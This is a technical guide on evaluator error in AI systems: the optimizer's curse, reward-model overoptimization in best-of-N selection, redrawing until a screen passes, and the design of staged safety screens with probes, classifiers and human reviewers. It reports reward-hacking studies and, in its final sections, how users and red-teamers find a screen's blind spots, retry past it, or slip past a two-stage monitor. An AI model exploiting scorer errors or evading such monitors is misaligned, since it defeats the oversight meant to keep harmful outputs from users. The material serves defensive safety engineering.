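Selective Strong Verification cannot detect the deep evaluator's mistakes, because it measures errors against the deep evaluator's verdicts. Suppose the deep evaluator passes 5% of bad outputs and never fails a good one. The algorithm directly accepts 5% of the bad outputs that the deep evaluator would catch. The bad outputs that the deep evaluator would miss also get through, escalated or not, unless the cheap evaluator scores them low enough to be rejected. The true false-accept rate could then be as high as 9.75%, although the algorithm would measure 5%.

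False rejects by the deep evaluator cause a different problem when bad outputs are rare. If 1% of outputs are bad and the deep evaluator catches 95% of them but also fails 5% of good outputs, only 16% of the outputs it fails are bad. The other 84% are good, and the algorithm would set its accept threshold mainly to avoid accepting them. Since good outputs tend to have high scores, this would push the threshold up and send far more outputs to deep review than the target requires.

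## Guard against selecting the evaluator's mistakes

The thresholds in the previous section apply to one output at a time. A schedule that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to pick one that the evaluator overrated. Redrawing outputs until one passes a check causes a related problem, because every extra draw is another chance for a bad output to pass.

### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is worth less on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three candidates all have a true value of 0, and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each candidate's score is right on average, but the highest of the three scores averages 0.85. With 30 candidates, the highest score averages about 2.

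The curse weakens when the candidates' true values differ widely, because the candidate with the highest score is then often the best one. In a correction to their paper (2007), Smith and Winkler give figures for three candidates with evenly spaced true values. With a gap of one standard deviation of the error, the evaluator picks the best candidate 73% of the time, and the winner's score is 0.54 too high on average. With a gap of three, these figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of one, so the curse weakens more slowly as the gap grows than it first appeared.

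The winner's curse can affect even a single candidate if a team adopts it only when it appears to be an improvement. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation.

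### Shrinking the winner's score

If true values and errors are both normal, a team can calculate how much to lower a high score. Let the true values v have mean μ and variance τ², and let each score be s = v + e, where e is an independent error with mean 0 and variance σ². The best estimate of v is then a straight line in s, with a slope equal to the covariance of v and s divided by the variance of s. The covariance is τ², because the error is unrelated to v, so

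expected true value = μ + (s − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

For example, suppose essays have a mean quality of 50, and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 10. The slope is then 0.5. The highest score among 100 essays averages 85.5, and halving its lead over the mean gives 67.7, which is the average true value of the winner. The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, because an essay that scores 85.5 has the same expected true value whether it was the best of 100 or the only one scored.

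Shrinking the scores can change their ranking, but only if some are noisier than others. An essay that scores 80, with the same error as before, has an expected quality of 65. An essay that scores 74, from an evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, has an expected quality of 69 and is the better choice.

According to a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the corrected values still depend on prior assumptions about the true values and the errors. Estimates from a labelled sample can replace these assumptions, but the accuracy of the correction then depends on the quality of the sample.

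Hu and Tang measured the overstatement in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small language model wrote four new versions of the instructions, scored them on a fixed set of selection questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. By the end, the selection score exceeded accuracy on the 600 questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

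The problem was worse when there was little left to improve. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA, a prompt optimiser, from the best program it had found. With 16 selection questions, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

### Why rare large errors are worse than normal ones

When an evaluator's errors are independent and normal, drawing more candidates raises the winner's expected true value, even though the winner's score overstates that value. Drawing more may not help when a few errors are very large. Suppose an evaluator scores 99% of candidates exactly right but scores a random 1% above all the others. The table compares this evaluator with one whose errors are normal and have the same variance as the true values. Values are in standard deviations of the true values, and the average candidate has a value of 0.

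| Candidates drawn | Winner's value, normal errors | Winner's value, 1% misrated | Chance that the winner is misrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 | 10% |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.53 | 18% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 | almost 100% |

With 10 or 20 candidates, the evaluator with rare large errors gives better results. With 1,000, it is no better than picking at random, because the sample almost always includes a misrated candidate. Shrinking every score by the same fraction does not help because the misrated candidates stay at the top. A correct adjustment would treat the very highest scores as evidence of an error.

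Errors that a generator can exploit do even more harm than random ones. A random misrating affects good and bad candidates alike, and a second evaluation may correct it. But if a scorer overrates candidates with a particular flaw, such as padding in a long answer, these candidates are worse than average and get the same high score every time. If they are three standard deviations below average, the winner among 100 candidates has an expected value of about −1, well below that of a random candidate.

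### Reward-model overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then selected outputs with the smaller models. As selection became stronger, the true reward first rose and then fell.

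For best-of-N, the average true reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N).

Here d measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the generator normally produces, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward of the outputs selected with them fell more slowly.

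The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with N, the reward can decline over a wide range of N. If it peaks at 16 candidates, for example, the gain does not disappear until about 4,200.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot explain why the true reward falls, because under the shrinkage formula a higher score always has a higher expected value. They attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They used GPT-3-family models and did not measure whether the large reward model matched human intent, so their values of α and β may not apply to current systems.

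### Best-of-N with flawed scorers in 2025 and 2026

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested how much harm errors in the top scores can do. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the score match the true reward except at the top of the range, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, best-of-N began to do worse at about 50 candidates. A method that did not always take the highest score got a true reward about 10% higher.

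They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. The data covered 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When the true reward rose and then fell as the number of candidates (N) grew, choosing a better N avoided the decline. Not selecting at all was best when the small model's scores were always at odds with the true reward. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment, also with 25% of the labels wrong, where results got worse beyond 16 candidates.

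Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as N grows. This is too broad, because the average can change direction several times if the true reward rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases. A team that is unsure whether its true reward meets this condition should test a wide range of N and not stop at the first decline.

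The problem also appears outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into actions. A verifier rated each candidate by combining a safety score with a task score. The experiment used 60 test cases with 75 candidates each and was repeated ten times. Choosing at random with a moderate preference for high scores gave better results than always taking the highest. But no single strength of preference was best on both measures for every type of error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

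### Does best-of-N work well at moderate N?

Best-of-N has a good practical record. Khalaf and colleagues note that it often matches more resource-intensive training methods, and Kwok and colleagues' tournament solved more command-line tasks by choosing among only five outputs. Gao and colleagues' results also support a moderate N, since the true reward rose before it fell as N increased.

What counts as moderate depends on how common large errors are. In the example with misrated candidates, the best N is about 8 if the evaluator misrates 5% of candidates, about 20 if it misrates 1%, and about 130 if it misrates 0.1%. A fixed N such as 64 would therefore be too large for some evaluators and too small for others.

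A team can find a suitable N from one set of labelled candidates. If it draws M candidates for a task, scores them all and ranks them from lowest to highest, the candidate at rank i would win a random sample of N with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. Averaging the true values with these weights shows how best-of-N would perform at every N up to M, without any new draws. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind.

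However, the average value can rise even as the winner becomes more likely to be misrated. With 1% of candidates misrated, the average value is highest at about 20 candidates, but 18% of the winners are then misrated, compared with 1% when the team draws only one candidate. If the misrated candidates are mediocre, the higher average justifies the extra errors. If they are harmful outputs that the evaluator rates as safe, best-of-20 makes the system much more dangerous while improving its average quality. Success at moderate N is therefore good evidence for using best-of-N to find useful answers, but weak evidence for using it to keep out harmful ones.

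### Redrawing until an output passes

Some systems draw a new output whenever a screen rejects one and release the first that passes. Let b be the share of draws that are bad, m the screen's miss rate and f the rate at which it wrongly rejects good outputs. On each draw, the chance that a bad output passes is bm, and the chance that a good one passes is (1 − b)(1 − f). Otherwise the screen rejects the output, with probability r. The chance that the process ends with a bad output is therefore

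bm + r·bm + r²·bm + … = bm / (1 − r).

Since 1 − r is the total chance of passing, this equals

bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

Screening multiplies the ratio of bad to good outputs by m/(1 − f) once, no matter how many times the system redraws. The table uses m = 10% and f = 5%.

| Share of draws that are bad | Chance that the released output is bad | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
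| 50% | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 49% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 91% | 9.2 |

So the screen that works well on ordinary prompts fails almost completely on prompts that nearly always produce bad outputs. Redrawing makes this worse because the system keeps drawing outputs until the screen wrongly accepts one.

A run of rejections suggests that a prompt is dangerous, meaning that most of its draws are bad. Suppose 99% of prompts are ordinary and give bad draws 1% of the time, while the other 1% are dangerous and give bad draws 99% of the time. The evaluator rejects 5.85% of draws from an ordinary prompt and 89.15% from a dangerous one, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is dangerous by about 15.

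| Rejections so far | Chance that the prompt is dangerous | Chance that the next output is bad if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 70% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% |

The system can use these chances to decide when to stop. Suppose a good output is worth 1, a bad one causes a loss of R, and returning nothing is worth 0. Even if drawing uses no resources, another draw is worthwhile only if the chance that a passing output is bad is below 1/(1 + R). With R = 4, the limit is 20%, so the system should stop after three rejections. With R = 100, the limit is about 1%, so it should escalate the case after the first rejection.

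In this example, unlimited redrawing releases about 102 bad outputs out of 10,000 prompts. A cap of two draws per prompt reduces that to 29 and sends 113 prompts to deep review. A cap of one reduces it to 20 but sends 668 prompts to review. These figures assume that the screen's mistakes are independent from one draw to the next. If the screen consistently misses the bad outputs that a particular prompt produces, the first one will pass whatever the cap.

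### Evidence from programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code. Language models wrote solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The study used the original tests to accept or reject solutions and a larger set of hidden tests to check whether they were correct. Less capable models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

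They also calculated the best limit on attempts when a correct program gained 1 point and a wrong program that passed lost up to 8. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the loss was high enough, it was best not to attempt a solution. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and later attempts were mostly on hard ones.

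The share of wrong programs rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Most of the gap between weaker and stronger models came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests might help more than changing the cap. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the formula for redrawing does not depend on the model. A stronger generator lowers b, and a better screen lowers m.

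### Comparing the remedies

The table compares what different remedies achieve in the example where 1% of candidates are misrated. The final check is a separate evaluator that catches 90% of misrated candidates and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. The team checks candidates from the highest score down and takes the first one that passes.

| Method | Winner's value if none are misrated | Winner's value if 1% are misrated | Chance that the winner is misrated | Average final checks |
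|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of 100 | 2.51 | 0.92 | 63% | 0 |
| Highest of 20 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 18% | 0 |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 1.73 | 1.59 | 10% | 0 |
| Highest of 100 to pass a final check | 2.49 | 2.25 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Highest of 20 to pass a final check | 1.84 | 1.80 | 2% | 1.2 |

*Shrinking the scores* would leave the first row unchanged, because it does not alter the ranking here. Its main use is to correct the overstated estimate of the winner's value. Hu and Tang found that shrinking scores with a system's own data removed most of the average overstatement when there were 16 questions, but the remaining error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across settings. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language model rankings, likewise found that correcting the scores reduced the inflation but did not make it easier to rank nearly tied models.

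*Capping N* means drawing fewer candidates and requires no extra evaluation. However, when the evaluator is good, the cap gives up part of the gain from drawing more candidates, and the team needs labelled data to choose the cap.

*Choosing at random from the top group* has a similar drawback. Khalaf and colleagues use a smoother version, in which the probability of choosing a candidate with score s is proportional to e^(λs). With λ = 10 and scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the chances are 72%, 27% and 1%. A larger λ increases the top scorer's chance, and λ = 0 gives every candidate the same chance. Setting λ well requires true values for a sample of outputs, just as setting N does.

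*A final check by a different evaluator* gives the best results in the table and adds only one or two deep checks per task. But it depends on the checker not sharing the first evaluator's errors. If the checker passed 80% of the misrated candidates instead of 10%, the winner among 100 candidates would be misrated 55% of the time. Several similar reward models can still share errors, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that using such groups reduces the exploitation of scoring errors but does not eliminate it.

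A check on new data is still not independent if it uses the same evaluation method. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate on average and the team selects and evaluates on separate data, yet none of the predicted benefit is real. The model fits a straight line where the true relationship is different, and the selected option lies where there is little data to reveal the mistake.

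Checking the winner against separate data may also fail to improve the choice. Hu and Tang used half of the questions to select a new version and adopted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. By the end of whole runs, this method scored 1.6 percentage points lower than keeping the best scorer, although the difference could be due to chance. Each half had fewer questions, and the system reused both halves in later rounds, so the second half was no longer a fresh test.

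Separate data was more useful for estimating how much the system had improved. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the system had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used during the run. Using these scores removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so a team would need several hundred unused questions to detect an improvement of a few points.

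## Build a staged safety screen for AI outputs

A search for one good answer can afford to throw good candidates away, but a safety screen has to reach a decision on every output. The usual design puts a cheap evaluator in front of a deep one, and sometimes puts people behind both. A team can build such a screen in seven steps:

1. Define which outputs count as harmful, and estimate the loss from releasing a harmful one and from blocking a harmless one.
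2. Run each evaluator on the same labelled sample.
3. Set the score above which the first stage escalates an output.
4. Decide whether the deep evaluator's verdict replaces the first score or combines with it.
5. If there are several checks, choose their order.
6. Estimate how many cases human reviewers will receive, and decide what happens to outputs they can't reach in time.
7. Audit a random sample of the outputs that pass, and pay people to look for harmful ones that the screen misses.

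### Catch rate and cost

Let r₁ be the share of harmful outputs that the first stage escalates, and r₂ the share of those that the deep evaluator catches. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the two evaluations, and q the share of all outputs that the first stage escalates. Then

overall catch rate = r₁ × r₂

average cost per output = c₁ + q × c₂.

In the running example, the overall catch rate is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and the average cost per output is 1 + 0.0585 × 100 = 6.85 units. A third stage would multiply the overall catch rate by its own catch rate and add its own cost times the share of outputs that reach it.

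The team has to measure r₂ on harmful outputs that the first stage escalated. In the earlier sample of 400 harmful outputs, r₂ is then 97.8% instead of 95%, so the overall catch rate is 0.90 × 0.978, or 88%.

### Where to set the first threshold

Escalating an output is better than releasing it when the expected harm that deep review averts is greater than the cost of the review. If p is the probability that the output is harmful and L is the loss from releasing a harmful one, the condition is

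p × r₂ × L > c₂.

With a loss of 10,000 units per harmful output and the figures from the running example, p must exceed 100/(0.95 × 10,000), or about 1.05%.

The table splits the 10,000 outputs of the running example into four hypothetical score bands. The first two bands contain the 585 outputs that the screen flagged. The last column assumes that deep review catches 95% of harmful outputs in every band.

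| Score band | Outputs | Harmful | Share harmful | Expected harm averted per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5,700 |
| Second | 485 | 30 | 6.2% | 588 |
| Third | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 57 |
| Lowest | 8,415 | 4 | 0.05% | 4.5 |

A review costs 100 units, so the team should escalate the first two bands and release the others. If the loss were 20,000, the threshold would fall to 0.53% and the third band would also be worth reviewing. Reviewing it would cost another 100,000 units and catch about 6 more harmful outputs.

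Whether to review a band depends on the share of harmful outputs in that band, not on the average across all flagged outputs. With a loss of only 1,000, the threshold would be 10.5%. Only the highest band would exceed it and be worth reviewing, even though 15.4% of all flagged outputs are harmful. It is also hard to tell which side of the threshold a nearby band falls on. With 6 harmful outputs in 1,000, the 95% interval for the third band's harmful share runs from 0.2% to 1.3%, so the true share could be above or below the original threshold of 1.05%.

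The earlier two-threshold rule implies that the team should block some outputs without review because they are so likely to be harmful. Suppose that blocking a harmless output causes a loss of 500 and that deep review never blocks one. In the highest band, blocking an output has an expected loss of 0.4 × 500, or 200. Deep review has an expected loss of 400, with 100 for the review and 300 for the chance that it clears a harmful output. In the second band, blocking has an expected loss of 469 and deep review only 131. Blocking the highest band and reviewing the second catches 88.5 harmful outputs instead of 85.5 and saves 10,000 units, but it also blocks 40 harmless outputs.

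### The order of several checks

Some screens run several checks in a row, such as a word filter, a probe and a language-model judge, and stop as soon as one settles the case. If the checks settle cases independently, the screen uses the least compute on average by running them in increasing order of compute divided by the chance of settling the case.

Suppose check A costs 4 units and settles 90% of cases, while check B costs 1 unit and settles 20%. Cost divided by the fraction of cases settled is about 4.4 for A and 5 for B, so A should go first. Running A first costs an average of 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1 units per case, while running B first costs 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 units.

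The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring checks. If A costs a and settles a share s of cases, and B costs b and settles a share t, then running A first costs a + (1 − s)b and running B first costs b + (1 − t)a. The first total is smaller when a/s < b/t. Swapping the two does not affect any other check, because the same share of cases reaches the pair and the same share leaves it unsettled. So if an order breaks the rule, swapping two neighbouring checks that are out of order lowers the total cost. Weitzman's rule gives the same order for boxes that contain equal rewards.

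The rule may not give the best order when the checks are dependent. Suppose three checks each take 1 unit of work per case and settle 50%, 45% and 30% of cases. If the first settles every case that the second would, the second is useless after it. Following the rule then takes an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 2 units per case. If the third check settles only cases that the first does not, moving it ahead of the second reduces the average to 1 + 0.5 + 0.2, or 1.7 units.

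Recalculating each ratio on the cases that remain would fix this example, but it does not always find the best order. Suppose checks B and C each settle 48 of 100 cases, with no overlap, and check A settles 50, 25 from B's group and 25 from C's. All three cost the same. Starting with A, which has the best ratio, takes an average of 1.77 checks per case, while running B, then C, then A takes 1.56. A team with only a few checks can try every order on its labelled sample, since five checks have only 120 orders.

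The rule also assumes that the order of the checks doesn't change the verdict. If A would clear an output that B would block, running A first releases it. Checks that can only block avoid this problem, but then their order hardly matters, because when 99% of outputs are harmless, almost all of them have to go through every check. A staged screen therefore saves work mainly by clearing harmless outputs early, which is also when harmful ones can escape.

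### Anthropic's probes and classifiers

A probe needs very little extra compute as a first stage because it reads activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained several monitors to recognise prompts that seek information about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless.

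Their simplest probe averages the activations over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. A better version scores each token (a word or part of a word) and keeps a moving average, where each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous average. The final score is the highest value the moving average reaches. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens where ten consecutive tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.01, but the moving average reaches 0.999. A single stray token scoring 1 would raise the moving average only to 0.5.

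This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computation as the main model. Retraining only the main model's final layer worked slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25% as much. Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential, so Cunningham and colleagues gave illustrative figures of 0.1% of the main model's computation for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer.

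Using either monitor as the first stage and a classifier based on the full model as the second cut the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. By the cost formula, the probe can achieve a tenfold saving only if it escalates no more than about 9.9% of harmless prompts. In some settings, the two stages together did slightly better than the full-model classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the stages made different errors, so the first removed many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, but few harmful ones.

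Anthropic later built a system for use with its public models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions designed to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid testers to find ways past each version. A method counted as a high-risk failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

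| Version | Compute compared with the first | High-risk failures per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a combination of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

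Reading each reply together with its prompt matters because a reply can look harmless out of context. The third version also did this, but in two stages. Its small classifier took about a third as much computation as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so it accounted for 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total computation. The obvious way to reduce the total further was to use less computation in the first stage. In the fourth version, a probe that takes almost no computation escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The formula gives a reduction from 0.43 to 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

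A probe that monitors a reply as the model writes it has to score every token, but its training labels only mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. The probe must therefore also score tokens in the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens. They also gave most weight in training to the passages that the probe rated most harmful, so it could rate a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty. Both changes reduced the number of harmful exchanges the probe missed on a fixed test set, and using them together worked best.

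The fourth version calculates its final score as 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, instead of letting the second stage overrule the probe. In tests, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This probably explains why combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, but this does less damage in a first stage, where a false flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

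The refusal rate comes from a trial in December 2025, in which the system scored a month of real traffic alongside normal service. It refused 0.05% of requests, or about one in 110 of those it escalated. Some of these refusals were correct, so wrongful refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%, but the first version in the table refused only 0.073%, and the two middle versions refused less than the final one.

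The failure rates are much less certain than the savings because they rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures respectively. For the final version, one failure in about 198,000 attempts gives a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, which contains the estimates for all three earlier versions. The versions also protected different models, and the questions and payments to testers changed. The evidence therefore supports a large saving without an obvious loss of protection, but it does not show that the final version is safer than the other two-stage system.

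### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen for requests that could help with cyberattacks. The first stage, a probe with two thresholds, clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. The work informed the probes that Google uses in public versions of Gemini.

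The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models tried as a second stage, with the probe chosen for further tests.

| Kind of request | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests, wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
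| Long harmful requests, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful conversations over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Each evaluator is better on some kinds of request, so combining them could improve on both. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either evaluator alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination with a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, that combination would send Flash about 2% of requests, assuming they were of average length. The confidence intervals for most settings overlapped, so the saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

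A probe can look reliable in tests and fail on a different kind of traffic. Real prompts to Gemini can contain up to a million tokens, but training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Two standard probes trained on short prompts missed 88% and 99% of long harmful ones. The chosen probe was also trained only on short prompts, but it scores each prompt by its highest-scoring group of ten neighbouring tokens, which reduced the misses to 3%.

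In the combined error, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-flag rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate, because attacks are rare and they wanted to avoid disturbing ordinary users. Like the penalties of Kiyani and colleagues, these weights apply to rates rather than individual errors. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and there is one test set of attacks and one of ordinary requests, a missed attack would still count for about 100 times as much as a false flag. A team that copies the weights without considering its own base rate could end up with a very different balance between missed attacks and false flags.

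### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, describes a two-stage screen. A fast classifier first decides whether a message concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model checks the message against a list of prohibited and high-risk activities and decides whether to block it. A topic is usually easier to recognise than harmful intent, but this design also sends legitimate security questions to the reasoning model.

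OpenAI set the first classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample that represented real traffic. It tested the reasoning model on difficult cases, including some that an earlier version had missed.

| Reasoning model's task | Share of prohibited or high-risk cases caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

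For responses, the monitor raised about three false flags for every correct one. OpenAI says it accepted this to catch more dangerous cases. It would be misleading to multiply 90% by 88.8% to get an overall catch rate of 80%. The 90% refers to all cybersecurity content, and the most harmful requests may be easier or harder to recognise by topic. The 88.8% comes from cases chosen for their difficulty, so the rate on ordinary traffic may be higher. The card also doesn't give the share of traffic that reaches the second stage or the compute saved, so we can't compare the system's compute use with that of the Anthropic and Google systems.

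OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) keeps the two stages and adds limits on high-risk content per account, above which an account may receive human review. Counting flags by account can reduce the damage from the monitor's errors. Suppose a screen makes independent errors and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. A user who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one flag but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. A user who sends ten harmful requests, each with a 50% chance of a flag, has a 95% chance of at least three. A security researcher whose ordinary work resembles an attack will collect false flags much faster, and OpenAI runs a verified-access programme partly for such users.

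OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes classifiers that read the model's activations, which OpenAI first used with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For some higher-risk uses, the system pauses a reply if the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, runs a second check, and then resumes or blocks the reply. The topic stage uses two kinds of classifier and escalates a message if either flags it. This catches more harmful messages if the two make different mistakes, but it sends more harmless ones to the second stage. OpenAI trains the model's own refusals of biological misuse separately from the classifiers, so that the two safeguards are less likely to share errors.

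### Human reviewers as the last stage

Human reviewers can settle cases that automated evaluators cannot, but their accuracy depends on what the earlier stages send them. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and later work on visual search supports this. Reading text is a different task, so the effect may be larger or smaller there.

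In the running example, the screen raises the harmful share of the review queue from 1% to 15.4%. If the deep evaluator also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless outputs it receives, it flags 110 outputs in total, of which 78% are harmful. Reviewers who check these flags see harmful outputs often. But only about 0.15% of the outputs cleared at either stage are harmful, so reviewers are most likely to overlook a harmful output when they audit those.

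A team can measure this problem by adding known harmful outputs to the audit without telling the reviewers which they are. Adding 111 of them to 1,000 passed outputs raises the harmful share to about 10% and the workload by 11%. If reviewers catch 70% of the added outputs, the team can estimate how many of the 1,000 passed outputs are harmful by dividing the number reviewers find among them by 0.7. This correction works only if the added outputs are about as hard to recognise as the real ones. Making harmful outputs more common may also keep reviewers more alert.

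The queue can also grow faster than people can clear it. Suppose the system flags 585 outputs a day and reviewers can handle 500. If the system picks the other 85 at random and releases them without review, about 13 of them will be harmful, and the total number of harmful outputs that get through rises from 14.5 to about 27. If it blocks the 85 instead, no extra harmful outputs get through, but it blocks about 72 harmless ones. When the remainder is released unreviewed, reviewing the highest-scoring outputs first reduces the harm.

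A team needs more reviewers than the average day requires, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of cases waiting or under review is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. That average is 9 cases at 90% of capacity and 39 at 97.5%. A small change in the screen can also overwhelm the reviewers. If its false-flag rate rises from 5% to 8%, flagged outputs rise from 585 to 882. The rule for handling cases beyond the reviewers' capacity is therefore part of the safety design, and a team should test it just as it tests the evaluators.

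Reviewers who see the screen's label may defer to it, which can be hard to notice. Suppose the screen is wrong in 20% of the cases in the queue, and a reviewer who judges independently is right 90% of the time. The reviewer and the screen then agree on 74% of cases. If the reviewer instead accepts the label without thinking in 40% of cases, agreement rises to 84%, but the reviewer's accuracy falls to 86%. A team that measured quality by agreement would wrongly conclude that its reviews had improved. The team can avoid this by asking reviewers for a judgment before showing them the label, at least for a sample of cases.

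### When users or the model seek out errors

A search algorithm may run into an evaluator's mistakes by accident, but a user who wants a harmful output has a reason to look for them. The average miss rate in a test can therefore be much lower than the rate in use. Suppose a screen misses 10% of the harmful requests in a labelled sample. It might miss every request of one kind, which makes up 2% of those requests, and about 8% of the rest. If users discover this weakness and half of all harmful requests become that kind, the same screen will miss 54% of them.

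Retrying has a similar effect to redrawing outputs until one passes. At a catch rate of 85.5%, a user who makes ten independent attempts has a 79% chance of getting at least one through. A two-stage screen is also vulnerable because a user who gets past the first stage never faces the second. Cunningham and colleagues warned of this weakness in their 2025 study, which did not test the monitors against people trying to defeat them. A random audit helps reveal the problem, but only after some harmful outputs have passed.

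OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show how far the results of a deliberate search can differ from an average. OpenAI paid testers to look for prohibited content that its reasoning monitor failed to block. In 2,151 hours, they submitted 279 reports, and experts confirmed 132. In a separate 1,375-hour exercise, testers found six methods that worked on all six sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute took about 10 hours to find a method that succeeded at least once in 200 tries on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed further strengthening but noted that it was only one of several safeguards.

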